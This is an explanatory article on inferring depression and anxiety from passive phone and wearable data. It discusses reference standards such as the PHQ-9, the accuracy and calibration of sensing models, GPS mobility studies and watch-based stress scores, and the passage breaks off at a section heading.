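# Inferring Depression and Anxiety from Passive Sensing: Validity, Calibration and How to State Uncertainty

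## What is inferred, from which signals, and how it is checked

Digital phenotyping measures a person's behaviour and state using data from their own devices. A phone logs its location, movement, screen activity and calls. A watch adds heart rate and steps, and a microphone picks up speech. Researchers call these records passive data because the user does nothing to supply them, unlike questionnaire answers, which are active data. Software can turn passive data into claims about depression, anxiety or stress. This is appealing because a phone keeps recording between clinical appointments, while a clinician otherwise relies on what the patient remembers of those days.

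The usual definition of digital phenotyping comes from a May 2016 paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by John Torous, Mathew Kiang, Jeanette Lorme and Jukka-Pekka Onnela, who described it as the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" using data from personal devices. The practice is slightly older than this definition. In 2014, Andrew Campbell's group at Dartmouth College ran StudentLife, which used the GPS, motion sensor, microphone and usage logs of students' phones to track their stress, mental health and academic performance. The StudentLife data are public and still in use. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of how people handle their phones, five of which used the StudentLife data.

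*Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 studies that applied machine learning (software that learns a rule from examples) to phone or wearable data on diagnosed disorders. More than half of the studies dealt with depression and nine with anxiety. The most common signals were heart rate, used in 28 studies, and amount of movement, used in 25.

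### From sensor to sentence

Suppose a woman leaves her phone on the bedside table overnight, and in the morning an app tells her she may be depressed. Each step behind that message has a counterpart in published research, and each can fail in a different way.

No sensor in a phone measures sleep, so developers infer it from several signals at once. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* (Busshart, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) lists the motion sensor, ambient light, battery level, microphone, screen status, and the times at which the phone locks and unlocks. The inference can fail when the phone is left in another room overnight, the battery dies, or the owner lies awake in the dark without touching it. Gaps in the record may not be random. In a study of 614 people that Busshart and colleagues reviewed, those who engaged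 less with the app and the Fitbit wristband tended to be more depressed, so the data may be sparsest for the people of most interest.

Next, the software reduces the night to a number, which researchers call a feature. This might be the longest stretch between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. without movement or screen activity, say five hours. Another developer might set different limits and get six. Ren and colleagues found similarly loosely defined features throughout the phone-use literature. "Call count" could mean incoming or outgoing calls, answered or missed calls, or calls with everybody or only the top five contacts, so two studies may disagree about call count because they counted different calls.

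A model then combines the features into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers train it on data from earlier participants who gave both sensor data and questionnaire answers. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) describe this step for speech in unusual detail in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*. They computed 375 acoustic features from each recording of a pregnant participant, kept the 20 that best separated people above and below a questionnaire cut-off, and passed those to a simple statistical classifier. They averaged its output with that of a second classifier, which used data about the participant's zip code area.

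With 375 candidate features and about 300 people, some features will match the questionnaire results by chance. If a researcher picks the best 20 using everyone's data and only then splits off a test group, the selection already reflects chance matches in that group. This leakage of test information into training inflates the measured accuracy. Wiley and colleagues picked the 20 afresh within each training portion. They also ran the procedure on shuffled labels to confirm that it then did no better than chance. The risk is greater in smaller samples, and the median study in the review by Shen and colleagues had about 60 participants.

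A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Researchers can also unintentionally inflate their results at this step by choosing the threshold that looks best on the same predictions the paper reports. Even a properly chosen threshold does not fix a bad model. The model of Wiley and colleagues flagged 64% of the participants who scored above the questionnaire cut-off and 62% of those who did not, so the flag was nearly worthless. The model still produced a score and a yes or no for every participant, as a good model would, so a single output is not enough to tell whether the model is good.

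The last step is to choose the wording that the user sees. Suppose the app produces a score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5. The message "You may be depressed" leaves out the score and claims much more than the sensors recorded, which was only that the phone lay still for five hours.

### Four claims that people run together

The app could have sent the woman any of four messages. "You slept about five hours" is a claim about behaviour, which a sleep laboratory or a diary could check. "That is less than usual for you" is a claim about change, which requires a record long enough to establish her norm, but 19 of the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed collected data for a week or less. "Your mood seems low" is a claim about a state, on which she is the main authority. "You may have major depression" is a claim about a disorder. For that diagnosis, the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric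 Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks. These must include low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause distress or impairment.

Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the next. A new baby, night shifts or a deadline can cut sleep without lowering mood, and a bereavement can lower mood without amounting to a disorder. The DSM-5 counts sleeping too little and sleeping too much as the same symptom, so even major depression can go with either less or more sleep. Ren and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in phone use. Of their 74 studies, 31 reported results for individual features, and no feature had a consistent direction of association with depression. They conclude that such data do not directly measure depression and work better as a complement to ordinary assessment. Shen and colleagues excluded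 studies that dealt only with passing mood or stress, reasoning that these do not by themselves reflect a diagnosis.

Behaviour and symptoms can be associated between people or within one person over time. In a between-person association, people who sleep less have more symptoms on average. In a within-person association, a person's symptoms rise in the weeks when she sleeps less. Either can hold without the other. A nurse who has slept five hours a night for ten years and feels well would look worrying compared with the general population, but not compared with her own past. An app that tells a user "you are getting worse" needs within-person evidence, which a study that measured each participant once cannot supply. Expressing each person's data relative to that person's own average may help. In a study of 65 people included in the review by Busshart and colleagues, this improved forecasts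 of depressive symptoms.

### The reference standards

Researchers check an inference by comparing it with a reference standard, usually a questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, respondents rate how often nine depressive symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, giving a total of 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10 or more. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, often because nobody is available to respond to a worrying answer. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a maximum score of 21.

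One of the nine PHQ-9 items is about sleep, so part of any link between measured sleep and the PHQ-9 total comes from that item and would exist even if sleep had nothing to do with mood.

To measure passing states, researchers use ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questions such as "how low do you feel right now?" several times a day in ordinary life. They don't have to remember two weeks at once, but EMA does not yield a diagnosis.

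Diagnosis requires one of several kinds of interview. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, liken a semistructured interview to a guided conversation, in which a clinician asks standard questions, adds others and judges whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word and needs no clinical training. The MINI is a short, fully structured interview designed to include too many people rather than too few.

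Diagnostic interviews take time and money, so most sensing studies don't use them. Of the 19 studies that Busshart and colleagues tabulate, 11 measured depression with some version of the PHQ and one lists a diagnostic interview. In this field, a report that a phone can detect depression usually means that the phone data predict a questionnaire score.

### The measures of accuracy

The table below defines the terms needed to understand the rest of the subject. Its examples all use the same invented group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression. An app flags 250 people, of whom 70 have major depression and 180 do not.

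| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group who have the condition | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases that the test flags | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged | 720 of 900, or 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 70 of 250, or 28% |
| AUC (discrimination) | Chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | With an AUC of 0.80, the case has the higher score in about 80 of 100 such pairs |
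| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 200 people given a 20% probability, about 40 have the condition |

Papers most often report AUC, but positive predictive value and calibration are more useful to the person who receives a message. A model can do well on AUC and badly on the other two. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability the model outputs would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Positive predictive value changes with the base rate. In the sample of Wiley and colleagues, where 56% of participants scored above the cut-off, a model with an AUC of 0.49 had a positive predictive value of 56%. In a population with a base rate of 12%, that value would fall to 12%.

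### Errors in the labels

All these measures assume that the reference standard is correct, and for the PHQ-9 that assumption has been tested on a large scale. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual records from 100 studies and 44,503 people, each of whom had taken both the questionnaire and a diagnostic interview within two weeks. The PHQ-9 did well for a one-page form. Against semistructured interviews, its AUC was 0.90, and a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 each.

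With those figures, in a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10% (about the rate in the pooled data), 85 of the 100 people with major depression score 10 or more, as do 135 of the 900 without it. So 220 people (22%) screen positive, and only 85 of them (39%) have the disorder.

An app that perfectly predicted the questionnaire result from phone data would flag the same 220 people, 135 of whom do not have major depression. A paper could truthfully report 100% accuracy in predicting the questionnaire result, but if the app told everyone it flagged "you have depression", it would be wrong more often than right.

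Real apps also mispredict questionnaire results. Suppose an app has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 against the PHQ-9, and that, among people with the same questionnaire result, its errors are unrelated to who has major depression. It would flag 332 of the 1,000 people, of whom 71 (21%) would have major depression. The same problem affects stated probabilities. Of 100 people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of scoring 10 or more, about 70 will do so, but on the same assumption only about 28 will have the disorder, so it would be a serious misreading to describe each person as "70% likely to be depressed".

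Some models may track the disorder better than the questionnaire they were trained on, because motion sensor readings do not depend on how a respondent tends to fill in forms. A study that scores its model only against the questionnaire cannot show this.

The 39% positive predictive value varies with the base rate, the people included, the cut-off and the setting. Negeri and colleagues put it at 23% for a base rate of 5% and 65% for a base rate of 25%. When they included only people with no existing diagnosis or treatment, specificity rose to 89%, which would raise the 39% to about 46%. At a cut-off of 5 or more, the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 53%; at 15 or more, these are 52% and 96%. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 80% in primary care in Botswana,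 using the usual cut-off and the MINI as the reference standard.

The choice of interview changes the result by about as much. The pooled sensitivity of the PHQ-9 falls from 0.85 to 0.64 against fully structured interviews, and to 0.74 against the MINI. Negeri and colleagues think this is largely because scripted interviews produce extra diagnoses that a clinician would not make, so the questionnaire appears to miss those people.

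The interview has errors of its own, and one way to estimate them is to check whether two interviewers reach the same diagnosis. The usual statistic is kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The most worrying figures come from *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), in which two clinicians saw the same patient on separate occasions and interviewed in their usual way. Kappa for major depression was 0.28 across four sites, with individual sites ranging from 0.13 to 0.42. For generalized anxiety disorder, tested at one site, it was 0.20. Post-traumatic stress disorder reached 0.67 under the same conditions, so agreement was not low for every diagnosis. If each clinician diagnoses depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician makes the diagnosis, the other agrees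 only about half the time.

Clinicians agree much more often about depression when they all have the same information. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, sent written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Across all nine cases, two doctors agreed only about 55% of the time, but 88% of those who read the depression case named a depressive disorder. That was a textbook case, adapted from a published casebook, which must have raised agreement. Still, the high agreement on a written case suggests that much of the usual disagreement about depression arises in the interview, from what the clinician asks and what the patient happens to say that day.

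Shabani, Masoumian and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*, found the same pattern with a semistructured interview in Tehran. For depressive disorders, two raters' diagnoses from the same interview correlated at 0.95. When an interviewer saw more than a hundred of the patients again after 7 to 10 days, the first and second diagnoses correlated at 0.40. Some patients may have changed in that time, but probably too few to explain the drop.

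Other studies found higher agreement. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, kappa on repeat interview was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder. That interview is standardized and covers the whole lifetime, which is a different task from judging the past two weeks. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites earlier tests of the SCID-5, the interview used in Tehran, with a kappa of at least 0.75 for major depression. Study design seems to explain much of the range from 0.28 to 0.77. Trained interviewers with a fixed set of questions agree fairly well, but clinicians working as they normally do, with patients who have several problems at once, often do not.

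The 39% could therefore be too low or too high. Some of the 135 apparent false alarms may be people whose depression the interviewer missed, and some of the 85 apparent hits may be people whom another interviewer would not have diagnosed. Interview diagnoses of anxiety are even less certain. Shabani and colleagues compared their interview with hospital psychiatrists' diagnoses and found a kappa of 0.69 for depressive disorders and 0.34 for anxiety disorders.

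## Cohort studies of movement and location

People with depression may leave home less often because they have lost interest in things, have little energy or avoid company. A phone that logs its position every few minutes would record this change. Staying home could also worsen depression by cutting people off from things that lift their mood, or a third factor, such as losing a job or falling ill, could cause both. Cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, can measure how closely movement and symptoms are associated, but they cannot easily separate these explanations.

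### From coordinates to features

Many location features come from *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The study's app recorded latitude and longitude every five minutes. The software labelled each point as stationary or moving, using a threshold of 1 km/h, and then grouped the stationary points into places. It added places until every stationary point was within 500 metres of the centre of its group, so two cafés on the same street would usually count as one place.

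Location variance measures how widely the points are scattered. It is the logarithm of the sum of the variances in latitude and longitude. Because variance squares distances, one weekend in another city can outweigh two weeks of local errands.

Entropy measures how evenly a person divides time among places. If p is the share of time spent at a place, entropy is the sum of −p log p over all places. Someone who spends 80% of the time at home and 20% at work has an entropy of 0.50, while an even split gives 0.69. The maximum entropy rises with the number of places, so normalized entropy divides entropy by the logarithm of that number. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.72 for the 80/20 split and 1 for the even split.

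Home stay is the share of time spent at home. The software assumes home is where the phone usually is between midnight and 6 a.m., which fails for night-shift workers. Total distance is the sum of the straight-line distances between successive GPS points, so gaps in the record shorten it. Circadian movement measures how strongly a person's movements repeat on a 24-hour cycle. Step counts come from the motion sensor instead of GPS. Software counts the regular peaks in acceleration that walking produces, so it misses steps taken while the phone is on a table.

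### The early correlations and the pooled ones

Saeb and colleagues recruited 40 adults through craigslist in 2013 and had enough GPS data to analyse 18 of them. Among these 18, PHQ-9 scores correlated with circadian movement at −0.63 and with both location variance and normalized entropy at −0.58. Normalized entropy alone separated people scoring 5 or more from the rest with 86.5% accuracy, but each group had only nine people, and the usual cut-off is 10.

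With 18 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.63 runs from about −0.85 to −0.23. In a sample this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 in either direction to be statistically significant, so any significant finding will look strong even if the true link is weak.

The same group then repeated the analysis on the StudentLife data, which cover 48 students over ten weeks. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) reports correlations from −0.43 to −0.46 for several features and presents them as a successful replication. The test was fair in that the researchers had no part in gathering the data. However, those correlations come from the 38 students who filled in the questionnaire at the end. Among the 46 students with scores from the start, the correlation was −0.29 for location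 variance and −0.31 for entropy, and only the number of places reached significance.

The best available check on these numbers is a meta-analysis by Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, which combined the results of 19 studies with 2,930 participants. The table compares its pooled correlations with those from the 38 students. The last column gives the prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new, similar study would probably fall.

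| Feature | 38 students, final PHQ-9 (Saeb and colleagues) | Pooled correlation (Terhorst and colleagues) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| Location variance | −0.43 | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Normalized entropy | −0.44 | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.13 |
| Entropy | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.35 to 0.10 |
| Number of places | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.04 |
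| Home stay | 0.43 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Circadian movement | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.91 to 0.64 |

Most of the links are much weaker in the pooled data. The link between home stay and symptoms falls from 0.43 to 0.10, and its prediction interval includes negative values, so in some populations people who stay home more might have slightly fewer symptoms. The pooled estimate for circadian movement is large, but the five results behind it vary so much that the true value could be zero.

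Even the pooled figures may be too high. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes about 194 people, and 15 of the 19 studies (79%) had fewer. None had registered its analysis plan in advance. Small and large studies gave systematically different results for six of the seven features that Terhorst and colleagues could test. For five of those six, the smaller studies found stronger links, as would happen if small studies that find nothing tend to stay unpublished.

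Distance is the exception, because its smaller studies found, if anything, weaker links, and its results agree closely with one another. The −0.25 for distance is therefore the most dependable figure in the table, although 1,046 of the 1,824 people it is based on came from one American dataset, LifeSense.

The evidence on step counts is harder to interpret. Bizzozero-Peroni, Díaz-Goñi and colleagues (2024), in *Daily Step Count and Depression in Adults*, pooled 33 studies of 96,173 adults and found fewer depressive symptoms in people who took more steps. In the studies that followed people over time, those who took at least 7,000 steps a day had a lower risk of later depression. But *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, a meta-analysis that compared depressed people with controls, found no significant difference in steps. It estimated that the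 depressed group took 0.58 standard deviations fewer steps, but the confidence interval ran from 2.40 fewer to 1.23 more, too wide to show whether depressed people take fewer steps. The total movement registered by a sensor, a broader measure, was 0.71 standard deviations lower in depressed people.

### What a correlation of −0.25 means for one person

Suppose a woman's total distance is two standard deviations below average, which means she travels less than about 98% of the group. With a correlation of −0.25, her predicted symptom score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 standard deviations above average. If PHQ-9 scores in the group have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5 (assumed figures), her predicted score is 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5, below the usual cut-off of 10.

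Individual scores scatter widely around this prediction, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.25²), or 4.84. So 95% of people like her would score within 9.5 points of the predicted 8.5. Scores can't go below zero, so the range is 0 to 18. Without any phone data, it would have been 0 to about 16.

On the same assumptions, her chance of scoring 10 or more rises from about 21% to about 38%, though these percentages are rough because real PHQ-9 scores bunch at the low end. That increase might justify sending her a questionnaire, but not telling her that she seems depressed, because she probably scores below 10. She is an extreme case, and the phone data would hardly change the estimate for someone whose distance is only slightly below average.

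### Changes within one person

The −0.25 is a between-person association, so it does not show what happens when one person starts to travel less. Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies that reported within-person correlations, and could not pool the results because the studies calculated them too differently.

The largest attempt to fill this gap is by Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Differential temporal utility of passively sensed smartphone features*. They followed 1,013 American Android users for 16 weeks with the LifeSense app and collected PHQ-8 and GAD-7 scores every three weeks. They deliberately recruited people with symptoms, so nearly three quarters scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 at the start. For each phone feature, they separated each person's average from their deviations from it. They related two weeks of phone data to symptoms at the end of those two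 weeks, one week later and two weeks later.

People in this sample tended to have higher PHQ-8 scores when they had spent more time at home than usual, with coefficients of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 at the three time points. A person's average time at home was not significantly associated with symptoms at any of them. Less regular daily movement was associated with higher current scores but did not predict later ones, so it may accompany low mood without being an early sign of it.

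These effects are small. All the phone features together, plus age, sex, place of residence and week of the study, explained about 5% of the variation in PHQ-8 scores. Of the 168 coefficients the paper reports for phone features, 19 passed the usual significance test, when about eight would be expected to pass by chance. The three results for time at home come from overlapping data, so they support each other less than three separate findings would.

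Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility*, estimated both between-person and within-person associations in 290 adults with a recent history of depression in the UK, Spain and the Netherlands, who completed the PHQ-8 every two weeks. Total distance, adjusted for gaps in the record, correlated with symptoms at −0.26 between people but only −0.08 within them. Home stay correlated with symptoms at 0.10 between people and 0.11 within them, but only the within-person correlation was significant. The strongest within-person correlation was −0.15, for entropy.

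For an app that monitors one user for signs of decline, a within-person correlation of −0.08 means that a fall of two standard deviations in distance predicts a rise of about 0.16 standard deviations in symptoms.

Movement can give early warning only if it changes before symptoms do. Meyerhoff, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety*, followed 282 people and found that when someone visited fewer or less varied places, depression tended to rise afterwards (r = −0.17). Changes in depression were not linked to later changes in movement. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found effects in both directions. More time at home preceded higher PHQ-8 scores, and higher PHQ-8 scores preceded less regular movement.

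In *Dynamic Bidirectional Associations Between Global Positioning System Mobility and Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found effects in both directions, from one day to the next, in 28 Taiwanese patients with depression or bipolar disorder. Perhaps movement and mood affect each other within days, and two-week averages obscure which changed first. Even a clear sequence would not prove that one caused the other, since an illness might keep someone at home one week and lower their mood the next.

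Two results in the study by Meyerhoff and colleagues also call for caution. Changes in time at home did not significantly predict changes in depression, although time at home is the main finding of Stamatis and colleagues. More time at gyms and similar places preceded *worse* depression (r = 0.18), which Meyerhoff and colleagues attribute to the many participants who never went to one. The two studies are also probably not independent, because Meyerhoff and colleagues recruited from the same registries and in the same month as the first wave of the larger study.

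Results in patients are also mixed. In *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry*, 131 outpatients reported more depressive symptoms in weeks when they took fewer steps, walked more slowly, travelled less far or stayed home more than they usually did. In *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes*, none of the five location features significantly predicted PHQ-9 scores, though the estimate for time at home was too imprecise to rule out a link.

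### Home stay, work and age

Home stay is the easiest of these features to explain to a user, but also one of the easiest to misread. Laiou, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2022), in *The Association Between Home Stay and Symptom Severity in Major Depressive Disorder*, studied it in 164 people with a history of major depression, recruited in London, Amsterdam and Barcelona as part of the same European cohort as Zhang and colleagues' participants. The researchers located each person's home from the phone's overnight position and measured the time spent within 60 metres of it during the two weeks before each PHQ-8.

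A one-standard-deviation increase in PHQ-8 score was associated with a 0.10-standard-deviation increase in home stay, with a confidence interval (0.015 to 0.184) that only just excludes zero. Age had more than twice that effect, at 0.24, and being employed lowered home stay by 0.45 standard deviations. The typical employed participant spent 19.7 hours a day at home, compared with 22.6 for the typical unemployed participant. A three-hour rise in an app user's daily time at home may therefore reflect a lost job, a retirement or a switch to remote work. Any of these might affect the user's mood, but the location data cannot show whether it has.

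The studies also disagree about weekends. In the student data, entropy correlated with final PHQ-9 scores at −0.55 on weekends and −0.34 on weekdays. Saeb and colleagues had expected a stronger correlation on weekends, reasoning that people choose their own movements when they have no classes or work, but their sample was too small to test the difference. Laiou and colleagues found a significant link between home stay and depression severity on weekdays but not on weekends, when participants spent a median of 22.3 hours a day at home and there was little variation. A rule learned from students at a small-town college may not work for middle-aged patients in three European cities.

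### Two studies from 2026

A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61 if half of a group count as cases, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Recent results from the Netherlands and Korea are close to 0.61.

Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, used the Behapp app to record location and app use for up to 43 days in 217 members of a long-running Dutch cohort. Of these, 109 had either a recent interview diagnosis of depression or anxiety or a questionnaire score above a threshold, and 108 had neither. The researchers computed 46 features and split the data into training and test groups in five ways. The number of journeys of at least half an hour between places was the only feature that proved useful in every split. People with symptoms made fewer of these journeys.

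A model using only that feature reached a median AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for a model using age, sex and education. It flagged 59% of people with symptoms and did not flag 64% of people without symptoms. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, it would flag 383 people, of whom 59 (15%) would have symptoms.

The paper reports that its confidence intervals included chance performance and that its test groups of about 43 people were roughly a third of the size needed to show that the model beats guessing. It also reports that the researchers kept only the journey feature after seeing how their first models did on the test data. This is a form of leakage, so even 0.61 may be too high.

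The Korean study, *Smartphone-based digital phenotyping for detection of high-risk depression and anxiety* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher headline figures. It recruited 455 adults for four weeks. Their phones logged GPS every 15 minutes and motion every second. The participants rated their mood, energy and anxiety daily and completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 weekly. The depression analysis covers 277 of them, including 55 classed as high-risk for scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9. No participant's data appeared in both the training and test groups.

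The best model for depression had an AUC of 0.82, but it used the daily ratings as well as the sensors. With sensor data alone, the reported AUCs were 0.62 and 0.65, depending on the type of model. With the ratings alone they were 0.69 and 0.72, so three questions a day predicted depression better than continuous sensing. The ratings also overlap with the PHQ-9 items, so predicting one from the other is partly circular, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the two-week window because it performed well in the same kind of test that produced the final figures, which may have raised those figures slightly.

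The group averages show why the sensors alone did so poorly. On Mondays, high-risk participants spent about 59% of their time at home and low-risk participants about 56%, a difference of roughly 43 minutes. Low-risk participants travelled much farther on weekdays, often averaging more than 80 km, compared with less than 25 km for high-risk participants, though a few long-distance travellers can raise such an average. In Laiou and colleagues' study, European patients spent a median of 89% of their time at home, so a threshold that identifies unusually housebound people in one study could include almost everybody in another. Models of this kind have also done poorly in large, mixed samples.

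All three studies lost many participants to missing data. Kim and colleagues could use data from 277 of 455 people for depression, Aalbers and colleagues from 217 of 405, and Laiou and colleagues from 164 of the 432 enrolled. Phones ran out of battery, operating systems shut down background apps, and some people stopped taking part. If depressed people leave more gaps in their data, as one study mentioned earlier suggests, the published accuracy may not hold for them.

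The type of phone also matters. The Dutch, Taiwanese and LifeSense studies analysed only Android users, while most of the Korean participants had iPhones. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* describes a much larger iPhone dataset, with up to 12 months of iPhone and Apple Watch data from more than 4,000 people, but its initial findings are about participation and how symptoms changed over time.

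### Anxiety

The evidence for inferring anxiety from location is much weaker than for depression. In the study of 1,013 people, Stamatis and colleagues found no significant link between any location feature and GAD-7 scores, either between people or within them, at any of the three time points. People did report more anxiety when they had been calling and texting more than usual. Meyerhoff and colleagues also found no link between GPS features and later changes in generalized anxiety. In the Korean study, sensor data alone gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63 for a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, and the results varied widely between test groups. The link may be weak because a person can worry all day and still go to work, shop and see friends.

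Meyerhoff and colleagues found no link between GPS features and changes in social anxiety either, although social anxiety ought to be easier to detect because avoiding certain situations is part of the disorder. Their one clear finding was that in people with both depression and social anxiety, more phone calls preceded more social anxiety (r = 0.25). They note that a few earlier studies did connect location with social anxiety. The Dutch study cannot resolve this disagreement, because only 16 of its participants had social phobia and it counted depression and anxiety as a single outcome. The two often occur together, so a model trained on a combined label may detect only the depression. If such a model were used to tell a user that she seemed anxious, that claim would not have been tested separately from depression in the underlying study.

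## Cohort studies of sleep, heart rate and wearable stress scores

A watch can record sleep and heart rate, which location data miss. Disturbed sleep is a symptom of depression. Worry can raise heart rate, so a watch might help detect anxiety, which location data detect poorly. Many watches also display a "stress" score, which looks like a direct measure of the wearer's state of mind.

### From the wrist to a score

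A typical wrist device contains a motion sensor and an optical sensor. The optical sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, which changes slightly with each pulse of blood. Software uses the timing of the pulses to compute heart rate and heart-rate variability, which is how much the gap between beats changes from one to the next. To compute RMSSD, a common measure of variability, the software takes the difference between each gap and the next, squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root.

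Small timing errors can badly distort RMSSD without affecting heart rate. If four successive gaps between beats last 800, 810, 800 and 810 milliseconds, RMSSD is 10 milliseconds and heart rate is about 75 beats a minute. If the sensor detects the middle beat 40 milliseconds late, the gaps become 800, 850, 760 and 810. Heart rate is still about 75, but RMSSD rises to 66 milliseconds. A single error has less effect in a recording of several minutes, but arm movement causes many errors.

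Software typically estimates sleep by dividing the night into short pieces, often of 30 seconds, and labeling each as asleep or awake. Garmin says it also estimates light, deep and REM (rapid eye movement) sleep by combining movement, heart rate and heart-rate variability. Sleep laboratories identify these stages with polysomnography, which records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, none of which a watch records.

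Someone who lies still but awake can therefore look asleep. *Assessing REM Sleep as a Biomarker for Depression Using Consumer Wearables* (Stretea, Milhem and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for Apple's software, which correctly labels 97.9% of sleep but only 75% of waking time. At those rates, a woman who sleeps for seven of her eight hours in bed is recorded as sleeping for 7 hours 6 minutes. If she sleeps for five hours and lies awake for three, the record is 5 hours 39 minutes. The overestimate is largest for the people who sleep worst, so it hides part of the difference researchers are looking for.

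Stress scores depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart without conscious effort. At rest, the heart usually beats more slowly, and the time between beats varies more, than under arousal. Every three minutes, Garmin's software combines heart rate, heart rate variability and movement into a score from 0 to 100, where 25 or less counts as rest. Garmin has not published the formula in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The score does not show what caused the arousal or whether the wearer disliked it.

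### Watch readings and students' own ratings

In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared these readings with how people said they felt. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and received four short surveys a day on their phones. They rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept.

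The researchers compared the stress ratings with the average stress score in the half-hour around each survey. They compared tiredness with Garmin's "body battery", a 0 to 100 estimate of the wearer's energy, and sleep quality with the hours of sleep the watch recorded. They excluded anyone with less than a quarter of the possible data, leaving 781 students for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

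The table gives the within-person results. The standardized link is the same result in standard deviations. The last two columns are estimates based on the paper's reported spread between students, assuming the individual links follow a bell curve.

| Rating and watch reading | Change in reading per one-point rise in rating | Standardized link | Range covering 95% of students | Students with a link in the unexpected direction |
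|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality and hours of sleep | 20 minutes more | 0.26 | 5 minutes less to 44 minutes more | 6% |
| Tiredness and body battery | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 | 4.7 points lower to 1.6 points higher | 17% |
| Stress and stress score | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 | 2.0 points lower to 3.0 points higher | 35% |

If a student went from feeling no stress at all to feeling very stressed, the two ends of the scale, the watch's stress score would rise by about three points out of 100 on average. The time of day made a much bigger difference, with scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning, however stressed the students felt. When the analysis left out the time of day, students' ratings explained about 0.1% of the variation in the stress score. For roughly a third of students, the score tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

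The study was exploratory, and Siepe and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. But they repeated it with 15 combinations of window length (15 minutes to four hours) and timing (before, around or after the survey). The coefficient for stress stayed between 0.17 and 0.67, so an unlucky choice of window does not explain the result.

Students' sleep ratings matched the watch data much better, and the link was positive for nearly everyone. Even so, the ratings explained only about 7% of the variation in recorded hours, partly because people can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly. The watch also showed students some of its readings. Those who saw their sleep total before answering the morning question may have adjusted their answer to match, which would inflate the agreement.

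The project aims to predict the onset of depression, so it excluded students who already had moderate or severe symptoms. Among those who took part, the severity of depressive symptoms did not affect how well the watch and the ratings agreed, but agreement could be better or worse in patients.

### Why felt stress and the score differ

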